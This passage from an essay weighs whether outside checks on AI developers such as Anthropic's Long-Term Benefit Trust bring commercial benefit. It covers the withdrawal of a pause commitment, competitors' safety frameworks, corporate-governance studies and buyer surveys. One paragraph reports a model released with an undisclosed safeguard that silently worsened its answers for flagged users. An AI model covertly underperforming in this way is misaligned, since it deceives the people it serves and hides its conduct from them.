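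Anthropic's main reason was that a developer that pauses alone lets the least careful ones set the pace. Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous, and longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. The US government had done little about AI safety. Some of the later safeguards also looked impossible for one company to implement alone, and the research organisation RAND had described the highest security standard as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to meet them, but said that this would defeat their purpose.

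Anthropic says its staff built filters to block requests for help with biological weapons because its old policy required them, and that the cost was reasonable. Anthropic therefore kept its promise while that was affordable, and withdrew it before keeping it became very expensive.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the policy closely thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund were more sympathetic. They preferred an honest retreat to a promise Anthropic was unlikely to keep, and noted that the old policy had given it a reason not to admit when a model crossed a threshold. But they thought Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. They suggested it could have made other promises that did not depend on competitors,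 such as requiring board approval before releasing very capable models.

The pause was not a binding commitment, because Anthropic could withdraw it without anyone else's agreement. The board approves changes to the policy "in consultation with" the trust, so the trustees had no veto. The trust's directors were also not yet a majority of the board, and became one only on 14 April, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026. The episode shows how little the trust could protect a published promise at that time, but not what a board with a majority of trust directors would have done.

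The trustees have gained some powers since. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires both the board and the trust to approve the risk report when Anthropic defends a decision largely by arguing that competitors' models are just as dangerous. Since late April, the trust can request an outside review of these reports and must approve the reviewers, according to the list of changes in version 3.4. Anthropic also now says it would "strongly consider pausing" in situations its promises do not cover. But in July it narrowed internal access to the full reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. The trustees' new powers are less secure than their votes for directors, because they come from a policy that the board can rewrite after consulting the trust.

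### Changes at competitors

Other developers had already loosened their promises. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2025, Google had dropped the pledge in its principles not to develop AI for weapons, and its safety framework relies on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". xAI put specific danger thresholds in a draft framework but left them out of the final version in August 2025. Stelling and colleagues point out that by then xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability.

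Commitments thus weakened under both kinds of governance. Checks at Anthropic and OpenAI did not stop either company from making its promises depend on what competitors did, although the promises might have weakened further without the checks.

### What the change cost Anthropic

There is no visible sign that Anthropic lost anything by dropping its promise to pause, as it should have if customers or investors were paying for that promise. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in late May, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, and the public offering in November broke records. Investors also had earlier warnings from SaferAI, which cut its rating of Anthropic's risk management from 2.2 ("moderate") to 1.9 ("weak") in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. The essay concludes that markets reward visible refusals, such as Anthropic's refusal to give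 the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude, and ignore commitments that gradually disappear from policy documents.

That conclusion is too strong, because growth this fast could hide a considerable loss. Suppose that dropping the promise cut Anthropic's value by 5%. Without the change, investors would have valued it at about $1,016 billion in May instead of $965 billion. Despite that $51 billion loss, the valuation would still have more than doubled in three months. The February valuation is even weaker evidence, since investors had probably agreed on it before the policy changed.

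The timing also makes the new policy's effect on customers' trust hard to judge. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon came to a head in the same week as the policy change, when talks collapsed and the government declared the company a supply-chain risk. Customers therefore learned at almost the same time that Anthropic had weakened one safety promise and had accepted a heavy penalty to keep another. Any trust it gained from the dispute could have hidden a loss from the policy change. Customers who disliked the change also had no obvious alternative, because no competitor had made a firmer promise, and those who had already built their systems around Claude could not leave quickly.

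Some people had never believed Anthropic's promise to pause. When the policy was new, traders in a prediction market gave the company roughly a one-in-three chance of ever pausing, and by June 2026 about 2%. A company loses little business by dropping a promise that customers do not believe, but such a promise cannot have won much business either. The evidence is therefore hard to reconcile with a large commercial benefit from the promise, though a modest one remains possible. It is much weaker evidence about the commercial value of the trust, which Anthropic kept, or of the safeguards that customers use every day, which it did not lower.

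Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, when revenue rose 45% in three months, a weak result by its standards. Mowshowitz mainly blames the quality of its models compared with OpenAI's, along with complaints about how long Anthropic kept customers' data. Neither problem has much to do with Anthropic's promise to pause.

Users reacted much faster to a change that affected their own work. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that would worsen its answers, without notice, for users flagged as building a competing frontier model. Researchers found a description of it in the model's documentation within hours, and one policy analyst called it "secret sabotage". About a day later Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible but kept the restriction. Nobody has shown that customers left, but the complaints fit the theory that customers care more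 about reliable service than about precautions against catastrophe.

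## Statistical studies of companies outside AI

Too few companies develop leading AI models for a statistical study, but economists have compared the governance of thousands of ordinary companies. None of those had anything quite like Anthropic's trust, but many had takeover defences, which are rules in a company's charter or in state law that make it harder to buy the company against its directors' wishes. Like a check, a takeover defence makes it less likely that a company will suddenly change how it treats its customers.

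### Takeover defences and large customers

A supplier's new owner may drop a product, cut staff or raise prices, hurting customers who have built their business around that supplier. When the British group WPP bid for the advertising agency Ogilvy in 1989, an executive at Seagram, an Ogilvy client, predicted "tremendous disruption".

Johnson, Karpoff and Yi (2015), in *The bonding hypothesis of takeover defenses*, tested whether newly listed companies use takeover defences to reassure customers. Companies with important business relationships had more defences than other companies. Among companies with such relationships, those with more defences had longer-lasting relationships, higher valuations and better results after listing. Their large customers also benefited.

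Companies choose their own defences, which weakens this comparison. A supplier that expects a long and profitable relationship has more reason to protect it, so good prospects could explain both the defences and the high valuation. Johnson and colleagues therefore also used differences in defences that came from a company's location and choice of law firm, assuming that these do not otherwise affect its value. That assumption would be wrong if the most promising companies hired different lawyers.

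*Discipline or Disruption?*, by Cen, Dasgupta and Sen, uses a natural experiment created by laws that 30 American states passed between 1985 and 1991 and that made hostile takeovers harder. Each law covered companies incorporated in the state, wherever they operated, so Cen and colleagues could compare companies in the same place and industry that had different protection from takeovers. They focused mainly on suppliers with a principal customer, such as one that bought at least 10% of the supplier's output.

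Under the new laws, yearly profit as a share of assets fell by 1.5 percentage points at companies without a principal customer, probably because managers who felt safer in their jobs made less effort. Suppliers with a principal customer did 1.1 points better, so their profitability showed no statistically clear change. They also won more large customers and kept them for longer. In a small sample of rival suppliers to the same customer, the supplier that gained protection grew faster and its competitor grew more slowly.

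Customers therefore rewarded protected suppliers, but on average the reward did little more than offset the losses from laxer management. Only suppliers that made a very large share of their sales to principal customers seem to have gained overall.

The laws were an imperfect experiment. Karpoff and Wittry (2023), in *Corporate Takeover Defenses*, point out that directors could usually waive them, most states let companies opt out, and some companies had lobbied for them. Cen and colleagues reply that their suppliers were typically too small to have influenced a legislature. Fich, Harford and Yore (2024), in *The Effect of Takeover Protection in Quiet Life and Bonding Firms*, found a similar split using these laws and others. After the laws passed, investors valued cash more highly at companies with major business partners and less highly at companies prone to slack management.

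The benefit of takeover defences also seems to wear off. Johnson, Karpoff and Yi (2021), in *The Lifecycle Effects of Corporate Takeover Defenses*, estimated that one more defence added an average of $23.0 million to a company's value when it listed, but subtracted $41.5 million from the value of a company that had survived for ten years. The effect turned negative four or five years after listing. By then these companies were benefiting less from large customers, and the costs of protecting management had risen. Yet in a typical year, 98.7% of companies with defences kept them all.

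Comparisons of young and old companies can suffer from survivorship bias, because the old group includes only companies that lasted. Suppose 100 companies list with many defences, and the 50 with the best products sell themselves to larger companies within ten years. The remaining 50 will look mediocre even if the defences did them no harm. Johnson and colleagues addressed this by following the same surviving companies over time, and found that the effect of defences worsened in those companies too.

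These studies support the theory that customers value a supplier whose conduct they can predict. But they are about protection from outsiders, which a controlling founder can also provide. For example, nobody can buy Meta without Mark Zuckerberg's consent. The studies therefore do not show that a checked developer has an advantage over a founder-controlled one. A takeover defence also makes managers harder to remove, so it does not help a customer who fears what the current managers will do.

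A founder can still agree to a deal, as Elon Musk did when SpaceX took over xAI. Anthropic's founders would find this harder, because a merger normally needs the board's approval and the trust can fill four of the seven seats. If customers fear a friendly sale as much as a hostile one, the trust offers them protection that founder control doesn't, but these studies did not test that.

### The dispute over staggered boards

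A staggered board is one of the strongest takeover defences. Shareholders typically elect a third of the directors each year, so a bidder needs two annual meetings to replace a majority. Critics say this protects bad managers, while supporters say it lets a company make long-term plans and keep its promises to customers.

The best-known early study, by Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen, covered 1995 to 2002 and found that companies with staggered boards were worth less relative to their assets. In *Is the Staggered Board Debate Really Settled?*, Cremers, Sepe and Masconale report that the low values came first. Companies with low values were more likely to stagger their boards, and their values tended to rise afterwards. This kind of reverse causation can mislead. Suppose a company's value falls from 100 to 70, its directors stagger the board to fend off a low bid, and the value then recovers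 to 80. Anyone who compares it with a similar company still worth 100 will think the staggered board did the damage.

In *Staggered boards and long-term firm value, revisited* (2017), Cremers, Litov and Sepe used data from 1978 to 2015 to compare the same companies before and after they changed their boards. They found no sign that staggered boards reduced company value, and they found a positive relation between the two at innovative companies and at those that depended on relationships with customers or partners. In a 2016 post of the same title on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, two of the three had claimed more strongly that adopting a staggered board raised value in general.

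In *Settling the Staggered Board Debate*, Amihud, Schmid and Davidoff Solomon disagreed with both sides, concluding that staggered boards help some companies, harm others and make no difference on average. They compared measuring the effect of staggered boards to measuring what irrigation does for crops when the farmers who irrigate carefully also fertilise carefully. Using data on up to 2,961 companies from 1990 to 2013, they reproduced Bebchuk and Cohen's negative result, but it disappeared once they allowed for other features of the companies, including their other takeover defences. They also reproduced the positive result of Cremers and colleagues, but it disappeared when they split the period in two, which they did because a company can change a great deal in 23 years.

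Cremers and colleagues replied that this method would probably miss a real effect. They made artificial data that resembled the real data but contained an effect of known size, and the method usually failed to find it. Few companies change their board structure, and splitting the period leaves even fewer changes in each part. The reply weakens the evidence that there is no effect, but it does not establish that there is a positive one.

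Natural experiments on staggered boards have produced conflicting results. In 1990 Massachusetts imposed staggered boards on companies incorporated there. According to *Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?*, the value, research spending, patents and profits of these companies all rose, mainly at the innovative ones. *Staggered Boards and the Wealth of Shareholders* studied two Delaware court rulings, issued a few weeks apart, one of which strengthened staggered boards while the other weakened them. It concluded that such boards lower company value. Part of the difference may come from timing, because investors reacting to a ruling consider their chances of a profitable takeover bid, whereas the results of extra research take years to appear.

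Like the companies that did best with staggered boards, AI developers spend heavily on research and have customers who depend on them. Guernsey, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *Thirty Years of Change* that staggered boards were still widespread among American public companies. Karpoff and Wittry note that small companies have adopted them more often even as large ones have dropped them.

### Independent directors

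Studies of independent directors come closer to testing a check on management, because such directors are supposed to refuse bad proposals. But formal independence doesn't guarantee that they will. When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, eleven of its fourteen directors were independent.

*The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 1998) compared the boards of 934 of the largest American companies in early 1991 with the companies' performance from 1985 to 1995. Companies with more independent boards did no better than others. Unprofitable companies had added independent directors in response to their troubles, but there was no evidence that this helped. The study could have missed a modest benefit, because troubled companies might have done even worse without the new directors.

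Better evidence came after Enron, when the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Many companies already complied, so researchers could compare them with those that had to change. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, found that performance improved when it was easy for outsiders to learn about the company and worsened when it was hard. Because these effects are opposite, an average across all companies could easily show no effect, as Bhagat and Black's did.

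This is a warning for AI developers because their products change every few months, much of their research is secret, and their outside directors depend on staff to explain test results. A trustee or director with technical knowledge would help, and so would the right to commission an outside review. Anthropic's trust now has that right for some reports.

Removing insiders may also hurt a company's performance. Bowen and Taillard (2025) compared companies that had to replace directors under the new American rules with companies that could relabel existing directors as independent, for example a former employee who had left at least three years earlier. Yearly profit as a share of assets fell by 2.7 percentage points at the companies that had to replace directors, relative to the others. Their overheads also rose and their staff became less productive. Both groups met the same rule, so the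 gap shows the effect of losing knowledgeable directors, not of letting outsiders block decisions. Anthropic has avoided some of this loss by keeping founders on its board alongside the trust's directors.

*Board independence and firm value* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) found that a Taiwanese law requiring independent directors reduced companies' value in both the short and the long run. Companies also tended to replace existing directors instead of adding new ones.

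CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (2024) reports that American companies that had to move to a majority of independent directors became significantly safer places to work. It compares workplaces before and after the rules changed, using data from 1996 to 2008. This is some of the best evidence that changing a company's board can change its daily operations. That is the first step in the argument that governance wins customers through better safety practice, though the study leaves open whether any customer noticed. Workplace injuries are also common and easy to count, so a board can tell whether its efforts are working, which is much harder with rare catastrophes.

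### Foundations as owners

The OpenAI Foundation has many older counterparts in northern Europe. Thomsen and Kavadis (2022) use the term "enterprise foundation" for an independent foundation that owns a company and has no owners itself. Founding families often set one up because they lack a suitable heir or want to keep the company from changing hands. The best-known example is probably the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk.

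*Industrial foundations as long‐term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared Danish companies owned by foundations with companies that had other kinds of owners. It found that foundations rarely sold their companies, and that the companies changed managers less often and had little debt. A customer who wants the same supplier with the same policies in ten years has reason to value all three. But a foundation that seldom replaces managers may be patient or may be failing to do its job, and the figures don't show which.

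Founders are also more likely to endow a foundation with a stable, profitable business than with a struggling one, so some of the stability may have existed before the foundation took over. *Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) added that nine industrial foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, had helped to fund the project, which the original article did not mention. This does not make the results wrong, but it is a reason to want a replication by researchers with other funding.

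### Public benefit corporations

There is less research on public benefit corporations, because American states began to create the form only around 2010 and few large companies have adopted it. In *The Future or Fancy?*, Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon (2021) studied investments in public benefit corporations by venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies. They found that ordinary profit-seeking funds invested, but mostly at an early stage and in fairly small amounts.

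The legal form therefore does not deter all investors. But a record of completed investments leaves out companies that investors turned away, and it cannot show whether the companies that did raise money would have got a better price as ordinary corporations. Survival and share returns are also hard to compare, because founders who choose the form often sell food, clothing or other goods to consumers who care about ethics, and their results depend on how those markets perform. Anthropic's listing raised far more than early-stage venture funds ever put into such companies, and those investments are weak evidence of how a public purpose affects a company of that size.

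### Founder votes as companies age

Special voting shares follow much the same pattern as takeover defences. *Sticking Around Too Long?* (Kim and Michaely, 2019) found that young companies with dual-class stock were worth more than comparable single-class companies and were at least as efficient. As the dual-class companies aged, their value declined and they fell behind in profit margins, innovation and productivity. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste) also found a valuation premium at listing that faded over the following years.

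These results weaken the support for founder control in Jay Ritter's figures on technology listings, because his comparison stopped after three years, when founder-controlled companies usually still have an advantage. They also suggest that checked developers have no obvious advantage in their early years as public companies. A founder with a clear plan may be worth more to a young company than an outsider who can block it.

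Individual companies differ widely from the averages. Google and Meta, for example, both listed with such shares and became very valuable. Any decline with age could also affect Anthropic, whose founders now have special votes, though the trust might limit it.

### Trusted companies in a crisis

Trust may matter most when it is scarce. *Social Capital, Trust, and Firm Performance* (Lins, Servaes and Tamayo, 2017) studied American companies during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, when the public lost confidence in business. It measured trustworthiness by pre-crisis ratings of social responsibility, which covered areas such as how a company treated its employees and the environment. Companies with high ratings had share returns 4 to 7 percentage points higher than those with low ratings. The highly rated companies were also more profitable, grew faster and borrowed more.

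Companies earned their ratings before anybody knew that a crisis was coming, which strengthens the study. But responsible companies may have differed in other ways that helped them, such as having better managers. The result also did not recur in the next crash. *ESG Did Not Immunize Stocks During the COVID-19 Crisis* (Demers, Hendrikse and colleagues, 2021) found that high ratings on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters did not protect share prices. The results may have differed because the pandemic did not begin with a loss of trust in companies.

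An AI accident that frightened the public would be more like the 2008 financial crisis. A developer with a good reputation might keep its customers while others lost theirs, although it might share the blame, as careful nuclear companies did after Three Mile Island. Lins and colleagues measured how companies behaved, not who controlled them, so a founder-controlled developer with a record of good conduct could benefit just as much.

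### Applying the results to AI developers

Most of the effects in these studies would be too small to notice in an AI developer's accounts. A gain like the 1.1 points that Cen and colleagues measured is tiny beside the growth of Anthropic, whose revenue would more than quadruple in a year even at the pace of its slow third quarter of 2026. Its governance could be bringing in as much extra business as any of these studies would lead us to expect, and no one would be able to tell. A small improvement in its models would probably matter more.

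Fast growth may also shorten the period in which a defence is beneficial. Johnson and colleagues used a company's age as a proxy for changes in its customers and managers, and they found the same pattern when they measured maturity by sales growth. A developer that multiplies its sales every year may stop depending on its first large customers within a year or two. However, its customers may depend on it more as they build more on its models. Cen and colleagues found larger benefits for suppliers that spent heavily on research or made durable goods, probably because their customers found them hard to replace. A hospital that has connected its records to Claude is closer to the position of those customers.

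The need for outside capital is the biggest difference between AI developers and the Danish companies, which could manage with little debt. *Real Effects of Board Reforms* (Han, Kim and Park, 2025) provides the most relevant evidence on this point. It covers reforms in many countries that made boards more independent. Companies raised more outside money and invested more after the reforms, and those that had been short of finance benefited most. These increases came from countries that let companies either follow the new rules or explain why they had not. Strict rules did not have this effect, perhaps because they broke up boards that were working well. Anthropic and OpenAI have had some of this flexibility, since they largely designed their own structures.

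But investors in those countries were getting directors whose job was to protect their money. Anthropic's trustees have a different job, so the study does not show that investors would invest more because of them.

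## Field experiments on job applicants and customers

Confounding weakens studies of existing companies. Experimenters can avoid it by telling randomly chosen people different things about the same employer or product. Most such experiments with workers have varied what they told people about charitable giving or environmental promises, and the few with AI customers have varied what they told people about privacy and advertising.

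### What workers ask to be paid

Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, ran two experiments on people looking for short jobs online. One used a fictitious company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do tasks of a few minutes for small payments. The 434 American workers named the lowest payment they would accept, up to 30 cents, for a minute of interpreting an image. Burbano drew a payment at random and gave the job only to workers whose minimum was no higher than that amount, so they had no reason to exaggerate.

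Before answering, 342 of the workers read about the company's donations to charity. They asked for 14.0 cents on average, while the other 92 asked for 15.8 cents. This 11% difference is weak evidence, because chance would produce one as large more than 5% of the time. The effect was much clearer among workers with perfect ratings from past employers. When they hadn't read about the donations, these workers asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and reading about the donations removed about 6 cents of that difference.

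In the other experiment, a real start-up advertised data-entry jobs on Elance, a site for freelancers. Some of the 79 bidders read that the company wanted to benefit the community and the environment. They bid $73 on average, 44% less than the others' average of $131. A few very high bids explain part of the gap, which fell to $33 when Burbano dropped the top and bottom 2% of bids and allowed for differences between the bidders. The message also promised customers "an excellent service", so some bidders may have responded to signs of a well-run business.

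Workers may accept lower pay from a charitable employer because they expect it to treat them fairly. On Mechanical Turk, workers who took an employer's donations as a sign of good treatment asked for less than others who had read the same message, but this is only a correlation. *Corporate social responsibility as a signal in the labor market* (2026) tested the idea by varying whether workers might later need their employer's help. The overall results did not fully support it. The predicted pattern appeared among men but not women, though this analysis was exploratory and could easily have produced that result by chance.

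An anonymous online employer might not pay at all, whereas a researcher at OpenAI or Meta can count on a salary. But a developer might promise the researcher computing power for safety work or freedom to publish, then withdraw it once the researcher has turned down every other offer. An outside check could reassure researchers that this won't happen, but none of these experiments tested whether it would.

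### Applications and quality of work

For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a data-entry company and advertised jobs in 12 American cities. About 1,100 people asked for details and received an email offering either $11 or $15 an hour. Around half of the emails, chosen at random, had four extra sentences explaining that some clients did charitable work and that the company charged those clients only its costs. The table shows how many recipients then applied.

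| Hourly wage | Standard email | Email with the charitable message |
|---|---|---|
| $11 | 30.1% | 38.2% |
| $15 | 40.8% | 49.4% |

The message raised applications by about 8 percentage points, roughly three-quarters as much as the extra $4 an hour did. That comparison is imprecise because, given the margins of error for the four groups, the true gain from the message could be anywhere from about 3 to 14 points.

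Hedblom and colleagues hired 170 of the applicants to record details from street photographs. Recruits who had seen the charitable message spent 17 fewer seconds on each photograph than those who had not (the average for all workers was 140 seconds) and were about 2 percentage points more accurate. They also worked about 20 minutes less per day. The differences in speed and accuracy are less certain than they look, because the raw comparisons treat some 62,000 photographs from only 170 people as independent observations.

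After adjusting for other influences on the recruits' work, Hedblom and colleagues estimated that the message attracted workers whose cost per unit of work was about 25% lower. By that estimate, a company with more than 411 such workers would profit from spending $1 million a year on social responsibility. A similar calculation for a check on an AI developer's board would have to include the cost of delayed releases, which could be far more than $1 million a year.

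Corporate social responsibility can also make staff behave worse. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni report that, in an experiment with more than 3,000 workers, 20% more of them shirked their main duty after the employer introduced social responsibility. They suggest the cause was moral licensing, the feeling that a good deed entitles you to a bad one. Hedblom and colleagues found the opposite among the people they hired, who worked faster and idled less on days when they saw on screen that the client was a charity. Nobody appears to have tested whether staff at a checked AI developer become careless because they think the trustees will catch any mistakes.

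The employers in these experiments made no binding commitments. The start-up on Elance only said that it wanted to be socially responsible, and a founder-controlled AI developer could say the same. If a non-binding statement is enough to lower pay demands, a developer may not need checked governance to get that benefit, at least until applicants learn to ignore such statements.

### Which commitments job seekers value

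The experiment closest to governance took place on Catho, a Brazilian job site. In *Polarizing Corporations*, Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues (2024) asked 1,206 job seekers to rate 20 made-up advertisements each. Pay, benefits and statements about the company's environmental, social and governance practices varied at random. Participants knew the jobs were not real, but also that Catho would use their ratings to suggest real ones.

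A positive statement or certificate about any of these practices was worth about 10% of average pay, or 60% as much as the option to work from home. The effect was strongest for environmental practices and for B Corp certification. B Corp is a private label for responsible businesses and is different from the legal status of public benefit corporation. Statements about governance had no statistically clear effect.

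That result is discouraging for checked governance, but the experiment did not test it directly. The sentences covered lobbying, bribery and whistleblowing, not who controlled the board. Applicants may expect any employer to ban bribery. Only about one in eight advertisements included governance sentences, so the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

Interest also varied widely around the average. Graduates valued the statements and certificates much more than non-graduates, who were close to indifferent. White participants and those with liberal or moderate politics also valued them much more than others did. *ESG Is The Most Polarizing Nonwage Amenity*, by the same researchers, reports that most other benefits appealed about equally to all groups. AI researchers are highly educated, so the Brazilian average may understate their interest.

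Swedish wage records suggest that such preferences affect pay. In *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026) asked 300 people to rate 95 industries for environmental sustainability, then examined private-sector wages from 2001 to 2017. Men in the most sustainable fifth of industries earned about 8% less than men in other industries who had the same occupations and similar education and military aptitude scores. Among people who worked in both kinds of industry at different times, the gap was about 5%. Within a single industry, staff at the companies with the best environmental ratings earned about 4% less than staff at other companies.

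This was not an experiment, and greener employers may be attractive for other reasons. Krueger and colleagues found no sign that shorter hours or faster pay rises explained the gap, but they could not rule out every other explanation. According to a 2025 summary of the research, the gap was larger for people with high cognitive skills, which again makes it more relevant to AI researchers. Wages were also higher in years when bad publicity damaged a company's reputation. If AI researchers behave similarly, a developer that breaks a well-known promise may have to pay its staff more.

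Krueger and colleagues studied the environment partly because governance is harder to compare between industries. Most people have a view on whether mining pollutes more than rail transport, but few could say which industry has better boards. Applicants to AI developers may also find governance hard to compare.

Researchers at leading developers can also have offers worth millions of dollars, and the percentages from these studies may not apply to them. Taking 10% less on a $3 million offer would cost a researcher $300,000 a year, which they might give up easily because it would hardly change how they live. But someone worried about AI could take the higher salary from a founder-controlled developer and donate the difference to safety research. Researchers can also talk to future colleagues for weeks before deciding, so a few sentences in an advertisement would matter less to them than to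 someone choosing a data-entry job.

### Choices among AI products

No published experiment appears to have tested how customers choose between AI products from developers with different boards, outside oversight or safety certificates. The nearest evidence is *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026), a survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Each respondent saw six pairs of imaginary subscriptions and chose one or neither from each pair. The subscriptions differed in price and in three features, and Zou used the choices to estimate what people would pay to avoid each feature.

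| Feature to avoid | Value per month |
|---|---|
| People reviewing conversations | $11.20 |
| Sponsored content in answers | $6.46 |
| Training models on conversations | $2.97 |

For highly sensitive tasks, the value of avoiding human review rose to $15.24. These amounts come from hypothetical choices, and people's behaviour suggests the real ones may be smaller. More than 80% of users said they were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

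Zou's figures are for the privacy protections themselves, but they allow a rough estimate of what a check might be worth to an ordinary subscriber. Suppose a customer thinks a ban on human review has a 60% chance of lasting, and learning about independent trustees raises that to 80%. The customer should then be willing to pay an extra 0.2 × $11.20 = $2.24 a month.

Most users probably know too little about the trustees for their beliefs to change. About 60% did not know whether their assistant's developer trained models on their conversations, which is easier to find out than who elects its directors.

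In Zou's figures, trust does not track governance either. Among people who had heard of an assistant but did not use it, 60% put Google's Gemini among their three most trusted, compared with 54% for ChatGPT and 41% for Claude. Gemini came first although Google's founders control the company without an outside check, perhaps because Google's brand is so familiar. Among Claude's users, 76% put it in their top three. Using Claude may have created that trust, or people who already trusted Anthropic may have been more likely to choose Claude.

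Customers respond to some commitments they can see. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) studied experimental markets in which the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, as a car mechanic often does. Sellers could let an AI model decide prices and treatment, and could choose its objective. Consumers were more willing to approach a seller when they could see the objective. When it was hidden, they approached no more often than when the model served the seller's interests. This supports the theory that a commitment must be visible to attract customers. But an instruction to a model is much easier to understand than Anthropic's charter, and it directly affects how the customer is treated.

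Unlike these consumers, a bank choosing a model supplier has purchasing staff who can spend months comparing suppliers and lawyers who can read a charter. It also loses more than an individual subscriber if the supplier later changes something the contract does not cover.

### An experiment on governance itself

*Sustainability Scores as Labor Market Signals* (Dauerer, 2026) is a registered plan for an experiment that would ask 3,000 German adults to choose between employers whose advertisements carry randomly assigned sustainability scores, and measure how much pay they would give up. Researchers could adapt it to governance by replacing the scores with a sentence about who controls the board.

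Researchers could show several hundred machine-learning specialists pairs of job offers from unnamed AI developers. Some offers would say that the founders can replace any director. Others would say that independent trustees choose most of the directors and that the founders cannot remove them. A third version could let founders and staff jointly overrule the trustees, to test whether applicants care how easily the check can be overridden. Pay, computing power, model quality and the company's stated mission would vary separately, so that researchers could distinguish the effect of the board from enthusiasm for a safety mission.

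Researchers could then use the choices to estimate how much salary the check is worth to recruits. If trustees made people 3 percentage points more likely to pick an offer, and an extra $100,000 a year made them 2 points more likely, the trustees would be worth about $150,000 a year per recruit. As on Catho, participants would have a reason to answer honestly if the researchers used their answers to match them with real vacancies.

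An experiment with real applications would be more convincing than one with hypothetical choices, but it would need many more people, since each participant in the hypothetical version can make many choices. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in applications from 36% to 39%, researchers would need about 4,100 people in each group, and there may not be that many qualified candidates.

Purchasing managers at banks and hospitals could compare supplier profiles in the same way. Some would read that they could change supplier in a day, and others that it would take two years. If customers value a check because they fear hold-up, the trustees should matter more to the second group. Some profiles should also include a written guarantee on data and service, to test whether customers who have that guarantee still value trustees.

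Researchers could also state in some profiles that the trustees had delayed the supplier's latest model by three months while a rival released an equally good one. They could then measure how large a discount the checked supplier would need to offer to keep the customer.

A short profile draws attention to information about the board that many buyers would never look up. Researchers could put this information behind a link in half of the profiles and count how many people open it.

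Anthropic or OpenAI could run a simpler experiment on real candidates and customers by describing its outside check in a random half of its recruiting emails and sales proposals. It could then compare how many people in each half accept jobs or sign contracts. This wouldn't deceive anyone, because the check exists either way. Some recipients would already know about the check, so the experiment would measure the benefit of advertising it and could miss much of the benefit of having it.

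## What business customers say and what they buy

Until someone runs such an experiment, the best evidence on business customers comes from surveys of the people who choose AI suppliers and from records of what their companies pay for. Buyers say they care a great deal about security and how their data is handled. None of the surveys appears to cover whether they care who controls the supplier.

### Surveys of buyers

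Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 3,003 American managers who influence their employers' decisions, 500 of them at companies with at least 5,000 staff. The managers rated how important each of 12 factors was in deciding whether to keep or change AI platforms. At the largest companies, 78% called accurate, high-quality output very important. Security, privacy and data handling came next at 75%, followed by legal, risk and compliance requirements at 73%. Total cost came eighth, at 52%.

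None of the factors Morning Consult discusses concerns a supplier's board or owners. A manager who disliked Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta might have counted it as a "risk", but the results would not show it. A manager can also rate all 12 factors as very important.

The reasons companies give for changes they have already made are better evidence, because they concern real decisions. Morning Consult asked about these reasons too, and so did Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that holds shares in Anthropic. Willison (2024) quotes the results of Menlo's 2024 survey, and heise's *Changing of the guard* gives those from mid-2025.

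| Survey | Quality or performance | Security | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, 2024 | 42% | 46% | 44% |
| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | 61% | 22% | 36% |
| Morning Consult, July 2026 (largest companies) | 49% | 48% | 22% |

The surveys asked about security in different ways, so its apparent collapse in 2025 and later recovery may not reflect a real change. Menlo's surveys combined security with safety in 2024 and with compliance in 2025, while Morning Consult's combined it with privacy and data governance. Menlo Ventures (2025) also had a small sample of about 150 technical leaders, of whom only 11%, or about 17 people, had changed supplier in the past year. If only those people gave reasons for switching, the 22% who mentioned security were about four people.

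Other surveys give similar rankings. The research firm Futurum found that buyers most often chose suppliers for technical expertise (52%), data handling and privacy controls (51%) and price (45%). Verdantix's *Global Corporate Survey 2026*, which covered 306 senior executives in 38 countries, found that companies prioritized security and how well AI fits their existing systems.

Buyers mention trust, but often as a reason to stay with a familiar company. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed 100 executives at very large companies for the venture capital firm a16z, which has invested in OpenAI. When an established software supplier offered a suitable AI product, 65% preferred it, citing trust, easier purchasing and integration with existing systems. Microsoft benefited most, though it has neither a controlling founder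 nor anything like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In Morning Consult's survey, 73% of the largest companies had approved or were using Microsoft's Copilot, compared with 20% for Claude.

These surveys are therefore evidence that buyers reward good safety practice, at least in protecting data. They do not show whether buyers reward checked governance, because it was not on the list of reasons respondents could choose from.

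### Checks before a purchase

In *Meet the father of Claude*, the investment firm InterCapital claims that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, public benefit status and safety research have made it "the default choice" in finance, law, defence and healthcare. The firm says these customers screen suppliers for governance and explainability before they buy.

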